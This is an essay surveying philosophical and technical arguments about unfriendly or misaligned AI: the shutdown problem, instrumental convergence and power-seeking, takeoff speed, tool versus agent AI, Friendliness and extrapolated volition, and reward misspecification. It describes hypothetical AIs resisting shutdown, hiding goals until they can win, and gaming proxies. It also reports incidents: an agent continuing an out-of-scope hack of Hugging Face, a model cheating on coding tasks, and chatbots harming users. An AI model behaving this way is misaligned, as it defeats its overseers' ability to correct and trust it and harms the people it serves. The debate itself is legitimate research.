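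*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a formal version of this argument by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. An agent faces a button that someone may press to turn it off. It can leave the button alone, or make a press less or more likely. Thornley proves from six assumptions that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects when nobody presses the button, and will try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. Most of the assumptions are standard conditions on consistent preference. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself, which rules out the last row of the table.

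Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof. He describes asking his dog to drop something it has picked up on a walk. The dog would rather eat the thing, but it drops it, and the natural explanation is that it prefers to drop it once he has asked. An agent could likewise prefer to go on working and also prefer to stop if told to. This answers the claim that any competent agent must resist being stopped, but it doesn't show how to build an agent with such a preference.

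### Would most agents really seek power?

Since 2024 several philosophers have examined instrumental convergence, and few of them accept it as Bostrom stated it. His definition combines two claims: that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents would therefore probably pursue them. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Thorstad would also find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He identifies a third claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on this claim, which is much stronger than the other two.

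Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying all their rivals, perhaps because they care at least a little about the welfare of people abroad. The comparison is reassuring only if an AI also cares about people to some degree, and the orthogonality thesis was meant to show that nobody can assume it does.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random, so that every way the world might turn out is equally likely to please her. In any one-off decision, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. But when she has three or more options, slight biases appear in which one she chooses. She leans toward actions whose results are more certain. In one of his examples, her chances of choosing each of three actions are about 38, 33 and 29 percent, rather than 33 percent each. She also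 tends to keep her present desires and to choose actions that leave her more choices later.

Gallow didn't find a general bias toward survival, resources or self-improvement. Having more choices ahead can even mean risking death. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same decision again. Most of her possible plans begin with roulette, so she will probably play. The case is contrived, since staying alive ordinarily keeps choices open, but it shows that the bias depends on the decision an agent faces. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to pick it.

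There are also mathematical results on the other side. In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They proved that when one action leads to a wider range of futures than another, most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour that action. The agent can't leave the shutdown state, so most shuffles favour avoiding it. In a simple case, an agent can be switched off or go to any of 99 other states, and it stays where it ends up. If all hundred rewards are different, being off is the best outcome in only one of every hundred shuffles.

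Thorstad objects to this kind of counting with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and from which it never returns. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will go there. Either the danger has an absurdly easy fix, or counting states shows little about what a sensible agent would do. He adds that real agents don't get their values by having them randomly reassigned among outcomes. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. The reversed values are mathematically possible, but he could not easily have ended up with them.

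Thorstad is right that a shuffle is a poor model of training. But the argument then depends on how reliably training gives an AI the goals its makers want, and a theorem can't settle that either way. He expects a superintelligence with imperfect training to conclude that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. Perhaps it would, but it might not act on that conclusion, which was Yudkowsky's point in denying moral internalism.

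Two papers dispute narrower points. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means, and that the existing accounts don't support the dangerous kind of convergence. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. Gallow, by contrast, thought that keeping one's desires was the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Both views can be right, because keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it even if dropping it isn't irrational. Gallow's point is more useful for predicting what an AI will do.

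The best defence of the thesis is Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). It defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, or of chances of outcomes, and proves that agents with random goals tend to choose more of it. But often we can't say which of two options gives more power, and then we can't predict which one an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals. An agent that is happy with nearly any outcome will want protection from the few it hates, while one that is hard to please will want a better chance of the few it loves.

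This uncertainty shrinks when an agent could gain a great deal of power. Whatever its goals, an agent could do no better than being certain of bringing about any outcome it liked, and near-total power is nearly as attractive. Most agents would then be tempted to seek it, unless they were already doing very well or the attempt had serious drawbacks. The fourth row of the paperclip table is an example. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He acknowledges that an agent's power needn't come at other people's expense. For example, if everyone sharing a pizza would give in to anyone who insisted, each of them has complete control over the toppings. He also isn't sure that aligning AI will be hard.

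The remaining argument is weaker than Bostrom's but still has some force. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid Gallow's objection by deriving an AI's interest in escaping human control from the assumption that it needs to persist, without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. But it concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". According to *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of language models, the philosophical criticisms don't eliminate the concern but change what evidence it needs.

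### Would there be a sudden leap?

An agent with a reason to resist is a threat only if it can succeed, so the argument also needs the third statement. In the paperclip example, a more capable AI is more likely to succeed and would gain more if it did. Caplan rejected the third statement because he thought Robin Hanson, a fellow economist, had won a long argument about it with Yudkowsky.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had that argument in 2008 on a blog they shared. In a post of 12 November titled "Fund UberTool?", Hanson noted that some tools help to improve other tools, sometimes in a circle. He imagined a company that gathers a set of such tools, improves them in private, and then suddenly emerges to take over one industry after another. He thought it would be a bad investment because progress comes from many small improvements, spread over many firms that buy from and copy one another, so no single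 project gets far ahead of the rest. He expected AI to develop in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that no company had ever been able to redesign the intelligence that does the improving, so an AI that could rewrite its own thinking would be a different kind of thing from a firm with good tools.

Neither man had direct evidence, since no such AI existed. So far, several companies have stayed within months of one another, which looks more like Hanson's picture than like one project getting far ahead of the rest. This doesn't settle what will happen if AIs come to do most AI research.

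Caplan also complained that the third statement covered only the possibility of a rapid rise, and he wanted a probability and a date. Yudkowsky accepted that only probabilities matter but refused to name a year, recalling that the physicist Enrico Fermi had put useful nuclear power 50 years away two years before he oversaw the first working reactor. Pressed to infer a forecast from his own behaviour, he said he seemed to be planning for somewhere between 8 and 40 years. He was more confident about speed. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if life was still going on as usual two years after an AGI passed a strict test of everything a human can do in an hour's conversation. Caplan said he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years, and driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities before the ten years were up.

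Hanson's objection applies mainly to the possibility that one machine suddenly takes charge. The third statement also covers the possibility that AIs get far ahead of people gradually. People would then have time to notice trouble, but the AIs would still end up far ahead. Tarsney's analysis suggests that in a world of many powerful parties, where none can hope for anything like total control and trying for it is dangerous, we can predict little about what an AI will do from the fact that power is useful.

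Some of Caplan's readers hoped that AIs would police each other, with a sort of Interpol to catch the dangerous ones. Another reader, Mark Bahner, asked where the human Interpol was that protects squirrels. A balance of power among AIs protects humans only if some of the AIs want it to. Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offered mosquitoes as a counterexample. Humans are far cleverer than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them in many places, but mosquitoes are still here. Karnofsky also thought we might prefer to trade with them, if trade were possible. But mosquitoes have survived because they are hard to get rid of, not because people respect them, so the example is comforting only if humans would be equally hard to remove.

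### Is "not automatically nice" enough?

Caplan mainly objected to Yudkowsky's conclusion. He thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature, group or species is automatically nice, certainly not humanity. He said the conclusion needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He accepted that premise, but only because of what governments might do.

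Caplan was right that the first statement, on its own, shows only that a bad outcome is possible. The second statement is meant to fill that gap, and he had accepted it, writing "Agree". If a powerful AI with some arbitrary goal would have a use for the atoms in our bodies, it doesn't have to be hostile to be dangerous. A reader called John observed that the second statement seems to imply that someone could make a dangerous AI by accident, without a malevolent government being involved. Yudkowsky asked Caplan which of three things he believed: that a paperclip maximizer cleverer than us would not be dangerous, that AIs would not become much cleverer than us, or that nobody would make such an AI except on purpose. The second option fits Caplan's agreement with Hanson, and the third fits his remark about governments. He can consistently hold both, but he then needs to show that AIs with bad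 goals won't arise by mistake, and he didn't argue for that.

The comparison with people is also less reassuring than it looks. Another reader, Swami, pointed out that humans depend on each other, which pushes them to be nice, at least within their own group. An AI that needed nothing from us would not face that pressure.

Goertzel, the AI developer who had disagreed with Yudkowsky about speed back in 2000, made a more detailed version of the complaint in October 2010. By then he knew the Singularity Institute from the inside. It had helped to pay for his open-source project, OpenCog, and he had held the title of its Director of Research. His essay, which IEET, a technology think tank, also published, attacked what he called the institute's "Scary Idea". This was the belief that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe will very probably bring about the end of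 the human race. He accepted that AGI *might* do so. He said that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument that it probably would, so he put one together himself, from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into something with no respect for them.
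- Once AGI reaches a certain level, it will quite probably improve itself extremely fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- Unless such a rise starts from a provably Friendly design, it will very probably produce an AI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible, though he thought great intelligence might bring some sense of connection to other minds. He doubted the rest. He thought human values were fairly robust because they have changed constantly through history and take many forms. He considered a very fast rise possible, but only after an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected it to reach that level gradually. He had no strong opinion about how likely the fourth premise was and thought nobody else had grounds for one.

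Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. Any proof about the real world depends on assumptions about physics, and physicists revise those. Nobody knew how to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. He proposed building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying how they behave before deciding whether to go on. In the meantime, he was more worried about "nasty humans" using early systems for destruction. Goertzel had a stake in the answer because he was building an AGI himself, and some of the institute's sympathizers had told him that going ahead was equivalent to killing everyone.

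Goertzel's reconstruction is fair, and he makes the same point as Caplan about possibility and likelihood. Experiment is also how people have made most technologies safe. His plan is weakest against the last claim in Yudkowsky's second statement, that an AI with bad goals would hide them until it could win. If so, good behavior in a toddler-level AI is poor evidence of how a more advanced one will behave. The plan works if early systems are too simple to deceive anyone, or if researchers can see what is happening inside them. Goertzel didn't discuss the problem in the essay, though he listed a pause in AGI development among the things humanity might choose once it knew more.

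### Would a Friendly AI, or a mere tool, be any safer?

Karnofsky read most of what the institute had published before explaining in May 2012 why GiveWell would not recommend it to donors. In two of his objections, he accepts that a powerful goal-directed AI would be dangerous and asks whether the institute had the right remedy.

One of Holden Karnofsky's objections to the Singularity Institute's plan was that an AI designed to be Friendly would probably turn out unfriendly. He imagined that the institute had built a superintelligent agent, had a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and had asked a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check that argument. Even then, he put the chance of an outcome as bad as the one from an unfriendly AI at more than 90 percent. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, but he quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong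 contributor, on cryptography. After decades of practice, experts in that field still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong, or that correctly prove the wrong property. The AI's goals might also be what the programmers had in mind and still be catastrophic, or the goals might be fine and the AI's picture of the world mistaken. Karnofsky called the plan "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", since by the institute's own reasoning a small error in any of these would be fatal and nobody could run a trial first.

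This seems a very strong objection to the original plan, and it has held up well. MIRI later retreated to modest sample tasks, and Yudkowsky called for a halt in 2023, which shows that the institute's side came to share much of the pessimism. But the objection does not weaken the four-step argument, because if even a careful attempt at Friendliness would probably fail, a careless one would be worse.

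Karnofsky proposed building tools instead of agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores them and displays the best, which the user can ignore. It has no goal in the world, and so no reason to trick anyone. In his account, both kinds of program work out which action would maximize some quantity, given the available data. The tool then shows the user that action and its likely consequences, whereas the agent carries it out. Where programmers can separate the calculation from its execution, they can leave out the execution. He thought that nearly all existing software worked this way, and that AGI probably would too. A tool-AGI could help people test a set of goals before giving it to an agent.

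Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) argues that calling an AI a "tool" hides most of the difficulty. A program that plans for the whole world can't check every plan, so its proposals depend on how it searches as well as on what the user wanted. People may also be unable to judge its answers. For example, the full explanation of why Deep Blue recommends a move is a tree of billions of positions. Rewarding the system for plans whose predicted results the user understands correctly creates new problems. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system only displays text, telling him that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost, as the system predicted.

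He also disputed the claim that software normally waits for permission. Computers reallocate memory, cars stabilize themselves, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds, all without human approval. People notice the programs that need their approval because the others run out of sight. Getting approval is often too slow or too expensive to be worthwhile, so he expected programmers to leave humans out wherever the machine could manage alone.

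That part of the reply has held up well, because AI agents are now widely used. Tarsney says they are usually built around a large language model, which isn't much of an agent by itself. A user gives an objective in ordinary words, the model writes a plan, and other software automatically carries out the plan and reports the results so that the model can revise it. In Karnofsky's terms, this puts the second step back into a tool. Tarsney's explanation is commercial, since a system that carries out complicated plans by itself can replace more human labour than one that only gives advice.

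Karnofsky was right that a system could become very capable across many subjects without anyone writing a goal into it, which the institute had doubted. Today's agents get their objectives as sentences, and people still dispute whether they maximize anything. His distinction between tools and agents is also useful in practice, since a company can still require a person to approve what an agent proposes. But approval takes time, and it takes longer when the agent takes more steps between checks.

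He had also considered that people might build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to do that would not bother with a theory of Friendliness either, and that the world would need security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This was an aside in a list of replies in 2012, but it is now the most practically useful part of the tool objection because almost anyone can start an agent.

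## Is the term too vague to be useful?

Karnofsky imagined a hundred experts checking whether an AI's goals were Friendly, which would have required an account of what "Friendly" means. Critics had complained since 2000 that no usable one existed. They made three complaints that people often run together: that the word doesn't specify whom the AI is friendly to, that nobody has a criterion for telling a Friendly AI from an unfriendly one, and that "unfriendly" suggests malice, which the people who use the term deny. A better word can fix only the last of these problems.

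### Friendly to whom?

In the autumn of 2000, Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that an AI that gets better at manipulating reality can also be Friendly more efficiently. On 1 October, in the thread *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Eugene Leitl (2000) replied that the same skill serves the opposite purpose equally well, and asked Yudkowsky to stop using the word "friendly". He wrote that a child molester thinks he is being friendly to the child, that the Nazis thought they were ridding the world of an ancient evil, and that the Koran, the Bible, *Das Kapital* and *The Road to Serfdom* are each good to some readers and evil to others. "Friendly is not observer-invariant," he wrote, meaning that what counts as friendly depends on who is judging. If Yudkowsky wanted to use an AI to impose his own idea on everyone, Leitl wrote, he should call it "Eliezer-Friendly". Barbara Lamar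 (2000) wrote later that day that she had made the same point to Yudkowsky near the start of the thread and had received no response.

Leitl's example of the molester is weak because the molester is wrong about what he is doing to the child, and hardly anyone would call that a matter of viewpoint. The books are better evidence because decent, well-informed people have long disagreed about them. If an AI reorganized society according to any one of them, many people would welcome it and many others would consider it a catastrophe.

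Yudkowsky (2002), in *QUES*, a message to another mailing list, gave an answer of sorts. He said he wrote *Creating Friendly AI* to show how to ensure "that it doesn't matter who the programmers are". The AI would start from its programmers' moral judgements and trace them back to their causes. It would discard causes peculiar to one person and build on those that nearly all humans share, such as the emotion that makes helping people feel good. It could also test the effect of replacing a programmer's own degree of altruism with a typical or maximal one. Programmers should use only methods they would be comfortable seeing a different team use, a rule he called the Law of Programmer Symmetry.

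If such a method existed, Leitl's objection would fail, since a team of Marxists and a team of Baptists would end up with the same AI. But nobody has shown that one exists. Humans share spite and tribal loyalty as well as altruism, so someone has to decide which shared traits the AI should strengthen, which is the kind of decision Leitl was asking about. Yudkowsky also accepted that there might be a range of equally good answers, in which case the AI would have to pick a typical one.

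### Words without standards

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, listed terms in the Singularity Institute's design guidelines that had no rigorous standard, including "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions". He found no definitions in the longer documents either, so the programmers, or the AI itself, would have to decide what the words meant. He expected the most powerful AIs to belong to wealthy organizations, which would define the words to suit themselves, with corporations building AIs to value profit and governments building them to value political and military power.

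*Creating Friendly AI* contained one real definition, but Hibbard thought it was unusable. The definition required the AI to know most humans well enough to distinguish what everyone shares, what varies by degree, and what is purely personal. He argued that only a superintelligence could do that, and that the AI would need values to guide it long before it became one.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied "Yes, I know" the next day, in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He called the 2001 theory "confessedly incomplete" and said it was alarming that he didn't yet have the full specification. A finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations that the AI knows how to perform. But he rejected Hibbard's reason for wanting definitions. He thought that no guidelines could force Friendly AI on a builder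 who opposed it, and that the real danger was a builder who got the definitions wrong, so that the AI did something he didn't expect. He wrote that anyone fighting over which values to give an AI was "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

This conceded that the 2001 theory had no criterion. It also made the gap's importance depend on whether people can give a powerful AI the goals they choose. If they can't, it hardly matters that a corporation would choose selfish ones.

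### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing definition in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes that the first superintelligence should do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's "volition" is for box B, because Fred would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

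The same reasoning applies to more than facts. Fred might want to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but see a simpler way after another week's thought. He might also decide to kill Steve, telling himself that Steve is a danger to others, when his real motive is hatred. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, the plan would horrify the person he wishes to be, so killing Steve is not part of his volition. People also change one another's minds, so the AI has to predict how they would develop together rather than separately.

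Each step takes the prediction further from the actual Fred. Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of the problem. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, for example if Fred would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

The AI then compares everyone's volitions and acts where they agree. It considers how strong and settled each wish is, so a firm wish held by 10 percent of humanity might block a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. Where the prediction is too uncertain, the AI leaves the matter open for people to decide. The procedure is only a starting point, because humanity's volition could replace it with something better. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about the rules on agreement within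 two days, but left them in the paper with a note saying so.

*Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) called collective volition an improvement because it no longer relied on "valid", "good" and "mistaken". But Hibbard doubted that people's volitions would converge, since any prediction yields a range of possible futures, and no single collective wish may fit them all. Yudkowsky had accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, in which case the AI should shut down without doing harm. He would let the programmers try other versions, but only about three, because anyone who tries sixteen is looking for the answer they like. Hibbard pointed out that shutting down the AI would not stop other groups from building a superintelligence by other means.

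A coherent answer could also be terrible. Yudkowsky considered a world in which 80 percent of people don't care about fairness even after extrapolation, and their volitions permit anyone with enough computing power to create innocent conscious beings and torture them. He called this "a real possibility". Christian Rovner, a correspondent, was uncomfortable that a majority could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from the people who believe in them, and that if he wrote down ten rights himself he would get at least three wrong.

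Yudkowsky's main safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and either let the AI proceed or stop it, but could not adjust the outcome. But he also thought that any really good future would contain something that horrifies us, as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans in 1800. The judge would therefore have to distinguish moral progress from disaster, and Yudkowsky's theory offers no criterion for doing so.

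Leitl's question also applies here, because someone has to decide that everyone's volition should count. Yudkowsky argued for counting everyone's by imagining al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give to an atheistic American who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, so they would advise him to distrust his present opinions and consult all of humanity, and they should then follow the same advice themselves. This argument works only on people who already suspect that they may be wrong. Yudkowsky acknowledged this by limiting it to projects cautious enough to doubt themselves and excluding anyone who just wanted to own the world.

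Coherent extrapolated volition defines a target but gives no test for deciding whether an AI is Friendly, which is its biggest limitation as far as vagueness is concerned. Working out what it implies takes a superintelligence, which was Hibbard's complaint about the 2001 definition. Yudkowsky regarded it as an "unfortunate disadvantage" that the new version was "less vague", because people could now argue about what it would produce instead of working on the technical problem. He announced that anyone who wanted to speculate about this on his mailing list must first donate to the institute, at $10 for 48 hours, though pointing out a problem was free.

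### Training on smiles

If "friendly" is too vague, one could replace it with something a machine can measure. In 2001, Hibbard proposed using human happiness. Simple machines would learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic motive, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

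In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine (quoted in Hibbard 2003, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*). In his 2006 draft chapter on AI risk, the mannequins became microscopic smiley faces covering the galaxy. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this a contradiction, because the machine was supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

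Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, answered that the AI would have no trouble telling them apart, and that the question is whether its goal counts both as smiles. He illustrated this with a story about the US Army that may not be true. Researchers trained a program on photographs of forests, half containing camouflaged tanks, and it then classified a hundred new photographs perfectly. But when the Pentagon tested it, it did no better than chance. All the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days, and the program had learned to recognize clouds.

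*Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on the dispute, sets out the general problem. Suppose the training examples are three smiles, marked as good, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, marked as bad. One rule that fits every example counts only human smiles as good. Another also counts microscopic smiley faces, and the examples don't rule it out because the AI never saw such a face while it was weak enough to correct. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 such pictures, and 2 to the power of *that* number ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Which rule the AI learns depends on how it generalizes, and its makers may not know how it does that. It also won't stop to ask what they meant because, as Yudkowsky had told Hibbard, "The AI *is* the code", not something that is given the code to look over.

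In his message in *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) replied that people agree about most classifications, because otherwise they couldn't understand one another. A machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. He said some cases would be ambiguous, but nobody thinks a microscopic smiley face is a human being. By then he had changed his proposal so that the machine would keep learning what happiness is from people's agreement, instead of having a fixed idea of it. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, since the AI could then fill space with tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

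Hibbard was closer to the truth about learning, since today's AI models easily distinguish a drawing of a smile from a happy person. But Yudkowsky also objected that even an AI that understood smiles perfectly and wanted as many as possible could wire people's faces into permanent grins, and smiles would then no longer be evidence of happiness. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites experimental evidence of a milder version of this. As Gao and colleagues trained systems harder on an imperfect stand-in for the real goal, performance on the real goal first improved and then got worse.

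Hibbard's later proposals show how a criterion grows as people look for loopholes. He proposed that the AI treat the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it has no reason to kill unhappy people. It should average happiness instead of adding it up, so that it gains nothing by changing the number of people, and it should give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Each rule is sensible, but each deals with a failure that somebody had already imagined. This weakens Hibbard's 2003 demand for a rigorous standard, because a precise standard can be further from what people mean than a vague word. In his best reply to Yudkowsky, Hibbard himself appealed to what everyone already understands by "human".

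### The suggestion of malice

A definition easily answers the complaint that "unfriendly" suggests malice, but even supporters of the term can forget the definition. Bach, Berleant and Potapov support MIRI's work on Friendly AI in *AIShield*, a report for the Lifeboat Foundation. They think an AI is highly unlikely to be jealous or aggressive, and that the most important danger is a badly designed AI with benevolent goals, which might eradicate malaria by killing all mammals. Yet they list this danger as one of three ways an AI might act "in a malevolent fashion".

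They also recommend giving AIs equal rights, so that they will be more inclined to respect ours, and treating animals better, to set an example for AIs. These measures might help with a machine that resents mistreatment or imitates how people behave, but they would do nothing about the malaria machine. So the word "unfriendly" encourages people to prepare for the wrong danger, a problem that "misaligned" mostly avoids.

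### Clear cases and a blurred edge

Vague words can still be useful. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are plainly bald. People knew that arsenic was a poison long before they had a full theory of health. We can call an AI that kills everyone unfriendly without agreeing on what a perfectly friendly one would do. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a hunter-gatherer named Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still wouldn't want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips.

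Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give this reply in *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that people disagree enormously about religion, policy, and right and wrong, but say most people agree that destroying all life on Earth would be bad. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, similarly remark that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, and infer that researchers who give the danger low priority must find it implausible.

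This reply succeeds for extinction. Leitl's Christians, Muslims, Marxists and free-marketeers would almost all object to being turned into paperclips, and they don't need to settle their differences to agree on that. The reply works best with the wiki's definition, which refers to great harm to humanity and doesn't mention friendliness. It works less well with Yudkowsky's later definition, which depends on what the AI aims at, because saying that an AI isn't aiming at idealized humane values requires some idea of what those values are. Recognizing in advance that an AI would kill everyone is a separate problem.

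The reply fails for outcomes that people would judge differently. Bach and colleagues imagine that Plato had built a superhuman AI and told it to create the perfect Platonic society and preserve it for ever. Plato would have been pleased, but people today might regret losing the social advances made since his time. Yudkowsky mentions *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from every harm and take away their liberty. Most readers would call those robots unfriendly, but some people would accept a lot of supervision in return for safety, and people don't agree on how much is too much. They would probably also disagree about an AI that enforced a religious law or abolished private property.

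How much the vagueness matters depends on what the term is used for. The clear cases are enough to argue against building superintelligence, because people need to agree only on what to avoid. But anyone trying to build a Friendly AI, as the institute was in 2001, has to choose among the contested outcomes or choose a procedure that will. *Aligned to whom?* is consistent on this point, since it calls for a halt and says that disagreement about an AI's ideal goals is moot at present because humanity can't get any particular goals into an AI.

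The argument depends heavily on that last claim. Developers can't guarantee an AI's goals, but they already have considerable influence over what their models will and won't do. As they get better at this, the question matters more, and there is more reason to worry, as Hibbard did, about who decides.

### Does "alignment" escape the complaint?

The change from "Friendly" to "aligned" did little to answer Leitl's objection. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, observes that the usual definition, on which an AI acts in accordance with human intentions or values, doesn't specify whose. He would ask instead whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides. One of his examples is software that predicts crime from biased arrest records. The communities it affects most have the least opportunity to correct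 it. A system can also work almost perfectly for one group while harming another.

Großmann objects to the way people use "misaligned" after something has gone wrong. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and almost any harmful result can be called unintended afterwards, so the word could become an explanation for every failure. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If transformers eventually cause terrible damage, it would be odd to conclude that this AI had been misaligned all along. He therefore wants people to set the standard in advance, much as Nesov wanted to judge the coin-tossing AI by what one would expect it to do.

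The word can be quite definite when there is a fixed standard. Großmann quotes an agent involved when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. The agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but said they should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The evaluator METR called this a misalignment incident, and you don't need a theory of human values to agree.

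But a standard as broad as "human values" can't be fixed in the same way, because people's values conflict and change, and AIs may help change them. Even narrow standards involve judgement. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues altered a language system so that it no longer associated "receptionist" with women but still associated "queen" with them. Most people would approve, but the researchers had to decide which association was a harmful stereotype and which was part of the word's meaning. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) relays a similar criticism, that developers use vague and inconsistent measures of "harmlessness", a common aim in training AI models.

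Some proposals try to get around this. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) argues that alignment needs no strict definition, because ordinary use fixes the word's meaning and a superintelligence could learn it from everything people have written. This has the same limit as Hibbard's appeal to consensus, since reading more of what people have written won't settle a question on which they disagree. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for the one correct set of values, but points out that someone must then define a fair process. Coherent extrapolated volition was an attempt to define one, and it had the same problem.

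Even researchers don't use "alignment" consistently. Jha and colleagues distinguish three meanings: doing the task that the user or developer wants, not making society worse, and not taking over the world. These aims can conflict. Someone worried about misinformation will welcome a model that makes fewer things up, while someone worried about a takeover may object that a more accurate model is also better at scheming. The EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent, but its discussion of audits doesn't distinguish these meanings, even though testing a model for demographic bias is very different from testing whether it can copy itself.

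Jha and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses the word specify what is being aligned and with what. By that standard, "unfriendly AI" in the wiki's sense is clearer than "misaligned" on its own, though only because it covers much less. For example, it doesn't help someone decide whether a chatbot's political opinions are acceptable.

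## Can the idea be tested against AI systems that exist?

Even a clear definition can describe something that nobody can check for. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue against building superintelligence. The three founded Mechanize, which is working to automate software engineering and eventually wants to automate all valuable work in the economy. They wrote the essay in response to critics who say the company's work will destroy the world.

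### The charge

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like present methods will end up with goals nobody chose and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals. Their main analogy is with evolution. Nobody could easily have predicted from how natural selection works that peacocks would grow enormous tails or that people would love ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI's internal numbers during training, to produce equally surprising results.

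Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes predictions about existing AIs. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual unfriendly superintelligence as proof. By their count, the chapter explaining the danger contains an 800-word dialogue between two aliens, over 1,400 words about an invented company and its invented AI, and almost no experiments. The book's online appendix does list six kinds of real misbehaviour, including a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", a Claude model that regularly cheated on programming tasks, and chatbots that drove users to delusion and suicide. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are rare and are all human failings, whereas the book predicts alien ones.

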